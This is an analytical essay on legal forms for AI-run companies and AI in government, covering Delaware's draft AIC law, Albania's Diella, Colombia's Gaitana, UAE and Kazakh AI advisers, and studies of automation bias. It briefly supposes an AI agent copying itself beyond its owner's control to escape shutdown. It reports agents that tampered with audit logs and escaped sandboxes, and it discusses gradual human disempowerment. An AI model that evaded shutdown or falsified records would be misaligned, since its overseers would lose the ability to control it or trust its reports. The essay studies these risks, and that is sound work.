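Another clause in the Delaware House of Representatives draft requires the member to keep the AIC adequately capitalised and lets creditors enforce that duty. After the break-in, the AIC owes $20 million and needs assets of more than $21 million to meet the test, but it has only $3 million. Read literally, the clause would make the LLC, as the member, put in more than $18 million, enough to pay the Ohio company in full. A court might refuse to read it that way, because the member would then be guaranteeing all the AIC's debts, which is hard to reconcile with limited liability. It would be better for the legislature to settle the point before such a case arises.

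Even if the Ohio company won that argument, the LLC might not have the money to pay. The LLC must show that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but the manufacturer that owns it also has limited liability.

Until the break-in, the LLC had formal authority because it could replace the agent, but the agent actually controlled the business. Afterwards, the LLC, the Secretary of State or the Court of Chancery could end Kestrel AIC, but none of them could recover the lost orders. The LLC could also switch off the agent, unless the agent had copied itself to a machine the LLC did not control.

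### Support, criticism and a letter from Congress

Nay, the head of Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argue that a ban on autonomous commerce would fail. They say a legal form would instead make an AI agent's conduct visible and traceable, and give victims a defined target for their claims. They point out that the ordinary corporation was also controversial when it was new. The AIC compares well with Bayern's empty LLC, which has no log, no capital requirement and no official able to shut it down overnight. But the AIC is optional, so a business that doesn't want to keep a log could leave its AI agent inside an ordinary company. The businesses most likely to choose an AIC are those that most value the limit on their liability.

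Many of the critics focus on that limit. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the AIC a solution in search of a problem, and Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that Delaware had no overarching plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies might cause. Patibanda-Sanchez answers that the state is trying to define where liability falls, and the presumptions about an agent's knowledge and intentions support her claim. Those presumptions would help a plaintiff who could not find a human at fault, but if the plaintiff's losses exceeded the company's assets, recovering the rest would depend on the courts enforcing the clause on topping up capital.

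Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a review by a Canadian law firm, raises an objection that more capital would not resolve. The risk of paying damages is only part of what keeps a human manager honest. She may also fear losing her job or reputation or going to prison, or she may have a conscience. An AI manager may have none of these reasons to hold back. The member still has some of them, but the AIC is designed to run without the member's supervision.

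The log may also be less reliable than its supporters suggest. Fasken notes recent reports of AI agents that manipulated records and audit logs, so it is unclear how to verify compliance when the agent can influence the evidence. The review describes guardrails built into each agent and a check before each activity, but the draft of 2 June contains neither. Journalists could not use Delaware's freedom of information law to get the records, because the draft exempts whatever companies submit to the programme.

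Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the proposal, replied to such worries by saying that the agents in the news had escaped from computing sandboxes, which are sealed environments, whereas Delaware's sandbox is a set of supervised legal rules. He compared the two to a firewall and a fire code, and said that nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. The distinction is fair as far as it goes, but legal rules that relied on containment known to fail would need revising. State Representative Frank Burns said in Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) that much of the drafting came before the security breaches became public, and that the liability protection would encourage people to use riskier models.

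Delaware also has a financial motive. Fasken reports that fees and taxes from registered companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and that Texas and Nevada have been luring companies away. The Secretary of State has indicated that income from AICs is one reason for the plan. This is the competition LoPucki described, although Delaware is trying to attract AI-run companies before anyone has shown that many businesses want them.

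Norm Ai's involvement has also drawn suspicion. Its chief executive announced the plan with the official who would run the programme, and Delaware Public Media found that the state had paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September. State Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the drafting subcommittee, said the subcommittee was working separately from the Secretary of State and was not looking for vendors. However, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) records that the Secretary briefed the subcommittee on a group she had formed to work out a structure for the sandbox, and that the subcommittee intended to turn those ideas into draft legislation.

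TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October 2026. He was concerned the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that he also feared regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use state rules to lock out competitors. He demanded documents going back to January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", by 9 November.

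Meyer remarked that a Kentucky congressman was writing to him a few days before an election, and said he would wait for the political pressure to ease. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* explains that the Democrats have since won both houses of Congress and will take over the committees in January 2027. Comer will then lose his power to pursue the matter as chairman. But Democrats have proposed making AI developers liable for harm, and the new majority might be no friendlier to Delaware's plan.

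As of late November, nobody had introduced the draft bill in the legislature, which returns in January. A month earlier, Griffith had told Delaware Public Media that the full AI Commission still had questions about it.

### States that deny AI personhood

Other states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that bars the state from granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah passed a law that forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, and that also covers plants, bodies of water and the weather. The Idaho and Utah lists were probably influenced more by campaigns for the rights of rivers and lakes than by fear of AI.

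These laws would do little to stop Kestrel AIC from trading in Boise. They prevent an AI from holding rights in its own name, but Delaware's draft gives the rights to a company and lets the AI run it, and Idaho recognises companies from other states. The draft does define "person" to include an AI agent where the word refers to an AIC's manager, which a lawyer in Utah might question. But a Utah court could decline to treat the agent as a person and still enforce the company's contracts.

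A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 bears more directly on the AIC. It would declare AI systems non-sentient, forbid them to own property or marry, and bar them from serving as a director, officer or manager of a company. It would also make their owners and users responsible for the harm they cause. A Missouri bill from the same year uses much the same wording, and Oklahoma legislators considered a ban on AI personhood in 2026.

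Ohio's ban on AI managers would conflict with the internal affairs doctrine, since choosing a manager is a core internal affair of a company. The doctrine is largely a rule about which state's law a court should apply, and a state's own courts will generally follow a clear statute that overrides it. But the Constitution limits how far one state may regulate another's companies. In 1982, the US Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law on corporate takeovers and observed that Illinois had no interest in regulating the internal affairs of companies from other states. Kestrel's lawyers would quote that observation, and Ohio's would reply that the state was protecting Ohio businesses from harm, as it has always had the authority to do.

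Ohio would have a stronger legal position with the rule about responsibility for harm. Under the Delaware House of Representatives draft, Delaware law determines whether a member must pay an AIC's debts, but another state's law may govern the AIC's liability for wrongs such as the break-in. The member also remains subject to other laws that penalise the member's own conduct. If Ohio made businesses liable for deploying an AI agent that causes damage there, the Ohio company could sue Kestrel Parts LLC for what the LLC itself had done, and Delaware's limit on a member's liability might not apply. A state worried about AI-run companies would therefore get more protection from a law on who pays for the damage than from a declaration that AI is not a person.

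### From company status to disempowerment

Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that personhood for frontier AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. They consider both natural personhood, which humans have, and juristic personhood, which companies have.

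They argue against natural personhood for AI because it rests on consciousness, which the architecture of current neural networks makes unlikely. They add that even a conscious AI would have the wrong kind of consciousness, and that the swarm-like way frontier systems operate makes the problem worse. If a thousand copies of a model worked on a task and 999 then stopped, it would be hard to say whether anybody had died, or how many votes the remaining copy should have. But they do not rule out artificial consciousness, and Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, rejects denying AI personhood merely because it is made of silicon.

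Juristic personhood doesn't depend on consciousness, since companies have it and nobody thinks they are conscious. The objection to granting it to AI is that humans would lose control, which could happen gradually under the Delaware draft. AI-run companies might undercut their competitors because their managers need no salary or sleep. Competitors would then hand over their own management to AI to keep up. Human owners would have less and less to do except collect dividends, and under the draft the AI agent may decide whether to pay them.

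An AI-run company could next claim the constitutional right to spend unlimited sums on independent political campaigning, which American companies have had since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010. Ehrett (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* that law develops by analogy, and that one could argue for AI personhood by analogy with the rights of business corporations. Legislators who came to depend on AI-run companies for tax revenue and donations would be reluctant to offend them. Humans would still own every company and hold every public office, but by then AI systems that nobody dared to remove might be making most of the important decisions.

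The best reply is that competition drives this process, rather than company status. It would push an ordinary corporation with a human board to delegate just as much, and the directors could approve whatever the AI proposed without reading it. A ban on AICs would leave those directors in place, with no duty to log what the AI did. Each further step would also require a human decision. A legislature would have to make the trial permanent, a court would have to extend the rights of companies, and owners would have to choose not to replace their agents. The draft act expires automatically, and the legislature could repeal it at any time for all existing AICs.

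This reply seems right about the cause, and it suggests that rules about who controls a company matter more than rules about what kind of company it is. Hoel and Aguirre partly agree, since they recommend control by natural persons, as well as registration and readable decisions. Delaware's draft would provide registration and some kind of record, but not day-to-day human control, because an AIC is by definition a company that an AI manages.

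The reply is less convincing about how easily humans could turn back. Delaware could repeal its law at any time, but it gets a third of its revenue from registering companies, so it would have good reason not to, and its competitors would be ready to take in any AICs that left. Other states could make AI-run companies pay for the damage they did locally, but would struggle to control who managed them. Congress could overrule all the states. Burns told Delaware Public Media that a federal takeover of corporate law was the one thing that could kill Delaware's company registration business, so the state has at least some reason to keep AI-run companies from alarming Congress.

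## Albania's AI minister and Colombia's AI candidate

Delaware's draft law would let an AI run a company because the company would hold the contracts and the money. But a cabinet post or a seat in parliament belongs to a particular person, so an AI could govern lawfully only if a state changed its rules on who may hold office, or if a human office-holder chose to follow the AI's recommendations. AIs have come closest to public office in Albania and Colombia. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that an AI had joined his cabinet, and in March 2026 an AI character appeared on Colombia's ballot papers for Congress.

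### What the Albanian decrees said

Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, introduced a piece of software called "Diella" to his Socialist Party on 11 September 2025 as a member of the government. The name is a form of the Albanian word for "sun". According to Dawn, Rama promised that Diella would make every decision on public tenders, in which companies bid for state contracts, and that this would make the tenders "100-percent corruption-free". Channels TV's *Experts Question Albania's AI-Generated Minister* notes that corruption in state contracts is a major obstacle to Albania's entry into the European Union.

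The legal documents, however, gave Diella no power to sign or award anything. On 12 September President Bajram Begaj issued decree 331, appointing Rama prime minister, and on 15 September he issued decree 333, appointing the ministers. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that both decrees also made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running Diella, the virtual minister of artificial intelligence.

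Rama's government won 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, according to Dnews' *Αλβανία*, and the leader of the opposition's parliamentary group threw a copy of the constitution at him. Deputies watched a video in which Diella, shown as a woman in folk costume, assured them that it had not come to replace people. A human minister would have spoken in her own right, but Diella's speech came out of Rama's speaking time because the decree made Diella one of his responsibilities, as he explained in Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

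The government's website nevertheless presented Diella as "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence", in a passage quoted in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*.

### What Diella does and who runs it

Diella launched in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's portal for online services. Its work was clerical: helping people find the right forms and issuing certificates. According to government figures, by September it had handled 972,000 interactions with the public, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal.

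The Constitutional Court later described Diella as a tool used in public procurement to process data on tenders faster and more efficiently, and so prevent unlawful conduct. By that description, Diella assists the officials who award contracts. Under Albanian law, the public body making the purchase, such as a ministry or a town council, awards the contract, and a losing bidder can complain to a procurement commission and then to a court.

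Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with help from Microsoft and runs it. In December 2025, the agency's director and her deputy were placed under house arrest, accused of rigging tenders. El Español's *Gaitana, la candidata indígena a las elecciones legislativas de Colombia* lists Diella's designer among the people anti-corruption prosecutors arrested.

Rama had argued that the technology was immune to bribes and threats. Software can't spend a bribe, but the people who configure it can. Suppose two firms bid to build a road. Firm A asks for €8 million and has 4 years' experience, while firm B asks for €10 million and has 20 years' experience. The system gives A 100 points for price and 20 for experience, and gives B 80 for price and 100 for experience. The result depends on how much weight each score receives:

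| Weight of price | Weight of experience | Firm A | Firm B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 92 | 82 | A |
| 60% | 40% | 68 | 88 | B |

An employee who changed the weights before the bids came in could give the contract to B, and the state would pay €2 million more. The program would have applied the same rule to both firms, and nobody would have bribed it. The change would not look suspicious, because there may be good reasons to value experience on a difficult road. The employee would have actual control of the tender, rather than the minister or the AI.

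### Why the Constitutional Court rejected the challenge

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry, had given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor any statute, and had ignored the rules on appointing ministers. The court rejected their application by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

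The court rejected the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to its announcement, reprinted in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). The judges can hear only the kinds of case that the constitution lists, and they considered whether this one fitted any of three of those kinds.

One of these is the review of normative acts, which lay down general rules. A decree allowing every minister to appoint a virtual deputy would be an example. The passages about Diella applied only to the prime minister, and the court found that they did not by themselves create any new power or state body, so it could not review them on this ground.

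The court can also settle disputes between state bodies over who holds a power. It held that such a dispute can exist regardless of what the bodies say, but only a party to the dispute, or someone whose powers it directly affects, may bring the case. The deputies had not identified any power of their own that the decrees had taken away.

This part of the ruling leaves a gap, because those best placed to bring the dispute had little reason to do so. According to Radio Nacional (2026), the deputies complained that the president had interfered with the powers of the prime minister, the cabinet and parliament. But Prime Minister Rama had announced the virtual minister himself, he led the cabinet, and 82 of parliament's 140 members had just voted for his government.

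Finally, the court can examine whether somebody was eligible for a constitutional office and whether the appointment was valid. The judges found that Diella was not an office-holder, whatever the decrees called it. It was an AI platform with no legal personality or capacity to act independently, and nothing in the decrees made it a member of the cabinet. According to the passages of the judgment in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the eligibility rules do not apply to Diella because it has no rights of its own, and it is not a ministry because it has no organisation, property or legal liability.

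The deputies had argued that a program could not be a minister. They lost partly because the court agreed that this program was not one, which left no appointment to annul.

The court's published reasons confirm that the judges declined to consider the merits. They did not declare the appointment constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* states. The decrees remain in force and Rama can go on calling Diella a minister, but the ruling does not establish that an AI may hold ministerial office.

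Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented. They would have ruled on the merits and struck down the passages, reasoning that a minister must be a natural person who can bear political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also rejected the idea that calling Diella a minister was merely a political choice or a matter of image, because statutes regulate how the cabinet and administration are organised.

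A third judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had said too much. In his view, it was enough that the passages contained no general rule. The court also considered disputes over powers and eligibility for office, which he said the deputies had not raised. That might have made it harder for somebody else to raise them later, because courts do not normally reopen what they have decided.

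Neither the majority nor the dissenters thought that software could hold the office, so they disagreed less than the vote suggests. If the dissenters had won, Rama would have lost the title of "virtual minister" but could have kept the program as a tool. The title might still matter in practice, because a junior official may hesitate longer to overrule "the minister" than to overrule a program without that title.

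### A rule for all public bodies

The court also held that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace a public power, a rule that applies well beyond Diella. Public powers come from the constitution and statutes, and they stay with the body or official to whom the law gave them.

Suppose a town council let Diella choose the winner of a school-meals contract and send out the letters, without any official making a decision. Under the court's reasoning, the council could not have transferred its power to the program, so a losing caterer would have a strong argument that the award was invalid. If an official had looked at the ranking for even ten seconds and signed it, that argument would be much weaker.

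The reasons published in November add that public bodies need a clear and foreseeable legal basis for using AI, particularly where its output may affect people's rights. They must provide human oversight, protect personal data, guard against discrimination and be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. The official who holds the power remains responsible and may not use the technology as an excuse.

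The court refused to decide the case on the merits, so it did not apply these conditions to Diella or rule on whether Diella has an adequate legal basis or proper supervision. Two Albanian civil society groups, KShH and SCiDEV (2025), had already concluded that the state's documents on AI offered technical guidance without clear legal duties, and provided no mechanism for oversight, responsibility or assessing the effect on human rights. Albania's national AI strategy was still a draft at the time.

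### The candidate on Colombia's ballot paper

Colombia's AI candidate began as a platform for voting on how to spend local budgets. Carlos Redondo, an engineer from the Zenú, an Indigenous people of northern Colombia, built it for young people in his community. Its AI summarised their proposals and helped them find a consensus. Redondo and his colleagues then gave the platform a blue-skinned avatar in feathered clothes and named it Gaitana, after an Indigenous leader who rebelled against the Spanish in the sixteenth century.

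They wanted Gaitana to stand for one of the seats in Congress reserved for Indigenous peoples. The National Electoral Council rejected the candidacy as unconstitutional. The constitution requires a senator to be a Colombian citizen by birth and over thirty on election day, and an avatar meets neither condition.

The council did accept human candidates. Redondo stood for the Senate, and Alba Luz Rincón, a sociologist from the Embera-Katío people, stood for the House of Representatives. Gaitana's name appeared on the ballot papers and its face was the campaign's main image, but the votes counted for the humans, as La República's *Podemos llegar al mundo* explains.

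Redondo told the news agency Efe, in an interview quoted by El Español, how he would have used the platform in Congress. When a bill came up for a vote, an operator would upload the text, and the AI would turn it into infographics and send them to the community. Members would discuss the bill and decide. The legislator would then vote as they had decided, and a blockchain (a shared digital ledger that is very hard to alter) would hold a public record of the result.

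Natalia Aase, the project's co-founder, told The Bogotá Post that at least 100 people would have to approve each decision. She thought this would prevent corruption, since nobody can manipulate a hundred people without knowing who they are. The rule would make bribery harder than if one person decided, but a hundred is a small number in a country of about fifty million, and any well-organised lobby could find that many people to sign up. The blockchain would show that nobody had changed the votes, but not whether the infographics had described the bill fairly. Most users would probably not read a two-hundred-page health reform themselves, so whoever controlled the infographics would have considerable power over the outcome.

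Redondo admitted to La República that the tool's users were mostly middle-class or rich, and that the project had failed to reach poorer communities and those with little internet access. A legislator who kept the pledge would therefore have followed an unrepresentative part of the electorate.

On 8 March 2026 Gaitana received fewer than 3,000 votes, less than 2 per cent of those cast for the Indigenous seat, so the question did not arise in Congress. Redondo said the campaign had once led in voting intentions but finished fourth, and he blamed hostile propaganda.

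Similar candidates had already lost elsewhere. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make his decisions, and lost in the primary. That year the businessman Steve Endacott also stood for the British Parliament in Brighton as "AI Steve". He promised to vote as local people instructed him through an AI system, and won 179 votes.

### What a promise to obey the platform is worth

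Suppose Redondo had won, and 100 of the 140 users who considered a health bill had supported it. If he had voted against the bill, his vote would still have counted as a vote against. Under Colombia's constitution, members of Congress represent the people as a whole and must act for justice and the common good. They are also protected from legal action over how they vote, so no user could have gone to court to enforce the pledge.

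The users also couldn't have removed him for breaking that promise. Colombian voters can recall mayors and governors, whose election programmes are legally binding, but not members of Congress. A court can strip a member of a seat for reasons such as a conflict of interest or the misuse of public money, but not for breaking a campaign promise. Dissatisfied users would have had to wait four years to vote for someone else.

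A political party could discourage a legislator from breaking the promise. The constitution allows parties to discipline legislators who defy a decision of their group, with penalties that range up to expulsion and can include losing the right to vote in Congress for the rest of the term. A movement might write into its statutes that its legislators must follow the platform. A legislator might object that the constitution expects her to use her own judgement and that no party may hand it over, and a court would have to decide. Even if the party won, its human officers would choose whether to punish her, so the platform's influence would still depend on people willing to enforce its results.

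### Whether a human signature is a real limit

In both countries, a human holds the office and the responsibility, and the system has as much influence as that human allows. Rama answers for Diella, and Redondo would have cast his own vote. Neither system has any right to its position. Rama could switch Diella off without compensating it or giving it a hearing. Citizenship for AI systems, which some writers propose for the sake of peace, would instead create rights that a prime minister could not simply withdraw.

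That does limit what an AI could gain through law. It does less to limit what an AI could decide, because the right to refuse a recommendation has little effect if nobody uses it. If procurement officials had time to study only a tenth of their tenders, the program's ranking would stand in all the rest, and the officials would be like the minister who signs files she has not read. A court can declare that officials remain in charge, but it would take evidence to find out how many recommendations real officials would overrule.

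The purpose of Rama's plan also conflicts with the court's rule. He wanted to take tenders away from officials because officials accept bribes. If officials may overrule Diella, a dishonest bidder can still bribe them. If they may not, the program is exercising their power, which the rule forbids. A partial solution would be to let officials depart from Diella's ranking but make them publish their reasons each time. The bidder would then need an official who could invent a plausible public excuse. The agency would also have to publish the scoring rules before the bids arrived, or the bidder could bribe a programmer instead.

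The prosecution of a human minister shows what else changes when software does the work. In November 2025 Albania's special court for corruption suspended Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister and infrastructure minister, and barred her from leaving the country. Prosecutors accused her of treating bidders unequally in public tenders. The government challenged her suspension, but the Constitutional Court lacked the votes to decide the matter and rejected the request, so the suspension stood, as Mesazhi's *Mbetet në fuqi pezullimi nga detyra i zv.kryeministres Belinda Balluku* reports.

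Nobody could take comparable action against Diella. A court could order officials to stop using the program, but a travel ban would have no effect on it and a criminal charge requires a person. If Diella ranked the wrong firm first, prosecutors would have to look for a human who had rigged the ranking or knowingly approved it. An official who had signed in good faith would probably have committed no crime. That official would still be responsible in the court's sense, since she could not use the technology as an excuse, but the consequences might be only a cancelled contract and an embarrassing hearing.

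The limit is strongest where a human has the time and knowledge to refuse, and others can check whether they ever do. Redondo's votes in Congress would have been public, so anyone could have compared them with the platform's results. Albania could allow the same comparison for tenders by publishing the AI's ranking alongside each award. If the two always matched, an auditor would want to know how many of the files a human had opened.

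## AI as adviser to the people who decide

The most intelligent people in any government rarely run it. Economists, epidemiologists and physicists give advice, and politicians who know much less about those subjects make the decisions. This suggests that intelligence alone does not bring power, so a very intelligent AI might become another expert whom politicians can ignore.

The history of the atomic bomb supports this view. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of his colleagues on the bomb project signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the weapon on Japan without first publishing surrender terms. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing. In 1949 Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, advised against a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered work on one anyway, and in 1954 the government took away Oppenheimer's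 security clearance.

These scientists understood the weapon better than anyone, but they had no troops, budget or voters. Expertise also does not settle what a government should want. An epidemiologist can estimate how many deaths closing schools would prevent, but not how much lost schooling is justified to prevent them. A politician who distrusts one expert can usually find another.

Some advisers have escaped these limits. Frederick Lindemann, a physicist and close friend of Winston Churchill, calculated in 1942 that bombing could make a third of Germany's population homeless. Churchill trusted him and could not check the calculation himself. In *Science and Government* (1961), the novelist and former civil servant C. P. Snow recalled that one rival scientist thought the estimate five times too high and another thought it six times too high. According to Snow, the survey after the war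 found it ten times too high. The air force already had orders to bomb cities, but Lindemann's figures helped to defend the policy.

An AI adviser could have the position Frederick Lindemann had as Churchill's scientific adviser, but in every department at once. It could comment on each agenda item within seconds and cite more documents than a minister could read in a year. A human critic might need weeks to find a mistake in its advice.

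AI's speed could also leave ministers with less time to think. A minister with 100 hours a month to study 20 proposals can spend 5 hours on each. If AI lets her department write twice as many, she can spend only 2.5. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser decides whenever he knows the facts and the minister does not. If she used to know the facts on half the proposals and her human adviser knew them on 60 per cent, he decided 30 per cent (0.5 × 0.6). If she now knows them on a quarter and an AI adviser knows them on 95 per cent, the AI decides 71 per cent (0.75 × 0.95). She can still reject any of its proposals.

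### Advice to cabinets

In 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, according to the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*. An undated page from the Abu Dhabi Media Office, *National Artificial Intelligence System*, describes the system as already sitting on those boards.

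On 2 September 2026 the UAE cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor. According to *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, its 32 AI advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each item the cabinet considers. They also follow up on the cabinet's decisions. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system links new topics to past cabinet decisions and gives a final recommendation on each subject. The government has not explained in its official announcements how the system relates to the advisory member promised in 2025.

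The AI has no vote, so ministers may reject its recommendations. The constitution keeps cabinet discussions secret, so outsiders cannot easily learn whether ministers ever do, and none of the announcements mentions a disagreement. Emirati voters do not choose the ministers, so they could not remove a cabinet that followed the AI too readily.

The AI advisers base their recommendations on what WAM calls an approved set of inputs and sources. That should keep out rumours and hostile propaganda, but it gives influence to whoever approves the sources. If the set included the energy ministry's studies of a proposed dam but not the fishermen's, the recommendation could reflect its sources accurately and still mislead the cabinet.

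The emirate of Abu Dhabi has a similar system for its Executive Council, which first used it at a meeting in September 2026. There, the crown prince approved plans that included expanding state nurseries from 3,253 children to 12,000 places. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting to use agentic* (2026) reports that the platform summarised proposals and that members could trace its outputs to the original documents. Members can therefore check whether a summary is accurate, but tracing would not reveal a relevant document that the platform had never received.

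A head of government can also take advice from AI without any official scheme. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He wanted to know what others had done and whether the government should consider doing the opposite. His spokesman said he did not give the chatbots sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT.

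Swedes had voted for the parliament that chose Kristersson as prime minister, and he could ignore any of the chatbot's answers or stop asking. His use of chatbots was therefore easier to reverse than the Emirati scheme, but it was harder to inspect because there is no public record of when he agreed with a chatbot or when it changed his mind.

### A vote on the board of a sovereign fund

Kazakhstan has gone further and given an AI a vote on the board of its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which manages state holdings in oil, gas, transport and energy. The government, the fund's sole shareholder, elected a system called SKAI to the board on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) explains that SKAI analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008, and runs on a closed system inside the country. Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided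 by a machine?* (2025) reported that SKAI could vote on strategic and financial matters.

By the end of 2025 SKAI had taken part in six of the seven board meetings since its election, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. In a rare account of its voting, the fund's head of digitalisation told a government briefing in January 2026 that SKAI gives an opinion on each item and had voted in favour of practically all of them, as had the other members. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), which reported his remarks, gives no example of a vote in which SKAI and the human members differed.

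A director who always agrees with the others has no effect on the result. SKAI is one of eight board members, so if everyone votes, its vote can matter only when the seven humans split four to three. Even then, its vote against a proposal would produce only a tie. This fits the suspicion Fergana raised when the fund presented SKAI, that the appointment was a publicity stunt. However, SKAI's opinions could influence the other directors before they vote, and the tally would not show it.

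The vote may also be unlawful. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors. The fund replied to critics that a special law lets its sole shareholder elect the board. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that this provision determines who chooses the directors, not who is eligible. In January 2026 the Russian news agency TASS reported that Kazakhstan's financial regulator had confirmed the natural-person rule binds every joint-stock company, including state-owned ones.

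Ospanov, a lawyer at the Central Asian firm Unicase, also asks how SKAI could vote in writing, as the board did at 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025. Somebody would have to sign the ballot for it, but the law forbids directors from delegating their work. He advises investors to ask for written assurances that the fund will compensate them if a court annuls a decision because SKAI took part.

Few people could bring such a case. Directors may challenge a decision only if they missed the meeting or voted against it, and the only shareholder is the government that elected SKAI. As with Albania's virtual minister, those best placed to go to court had supported the appointment. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* still lists SKAI as a director, although the fund counts only the four outside humans as independent directors. The government could remove SKAI at any time, and the human directors could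 outvote it.

In November 2026 a court ordered the arrest of the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on suspicion of corruption. He had called SKAI's appointment a "quantum leap". The alleged crime may have had nothing to do with the board's papers, so the arrest is not evidence that SKAI failed. Interfax reported that the prime minister, who chairs the board, promised stronger audit committees and more personal responsibility for managers. An AI cannot bear personal responsibility, though it might help an audit committee.

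International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi company, avoided the question of whether an AI director's vote is valid by making its AI a board observer instead. According to Ospanov, the AI follows discussions as they happen and suggests solutions. It may influence the board as much as a director would.

### How often people follow a machine

Votes are weak evidence of whether people defer to AI, but experiments can compare how people make the same decision with good advice, bad advice and no advice. The results of these experiments vary widely.

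*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch studies in which people decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew. Some saw a prediction attributed to an algorithm, while others saw an equivalent one attributed to human experts. Participants did not follow the algorithm's prediction more than the experts' in the first two studies, with about 1,500 people, or in the third, with 1,345 civil servants. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which the tax authority's use of an algorithm had helped to ruin thousands of families, which may have made them more cautious. The studies also don't rule out excessive deference to algorithms, since people may defer too much to human experts as well.

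Bad advice had a much larger effect on doctors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays using suggestions they believed came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
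| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The study was small, but the size of the drop is alarming because the radiologists could see the image and were trained to read it. The drop was smaller among experienced radiologists, but still large. A transport minister reading an AI's forecast of freight traffic would lack both the training and the raw data to check it.

Officials do sometimes resist an algorithm's advice. Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consult a computerised risk score before deciding on bail. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the judges changed their practice at first and then drifted back to their old habits. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave staff at a child protection hotline some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the staff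 were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had spoken to the callers and could look up the family's history, so they had other information to check the score against.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the campaign group Panoptykon found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Some lacked the time, and some feared having to explain themselves to a supervisor. The program might usually have been right, so the low rate of changes does not prove that clerks were careless. Testing that would require counting how many of the program's mistakes they caught.

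### Rules that require a human

Many laws respond to this problem by requiring a human to supervise the machine. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded from earlier research that people generally could not supervise as these policies expected. He thought the policies also did harm, because they made faulty systems look safe and shifted blame to front-line staff. He proposed that before adopting a system, an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and let the public review that evidence.

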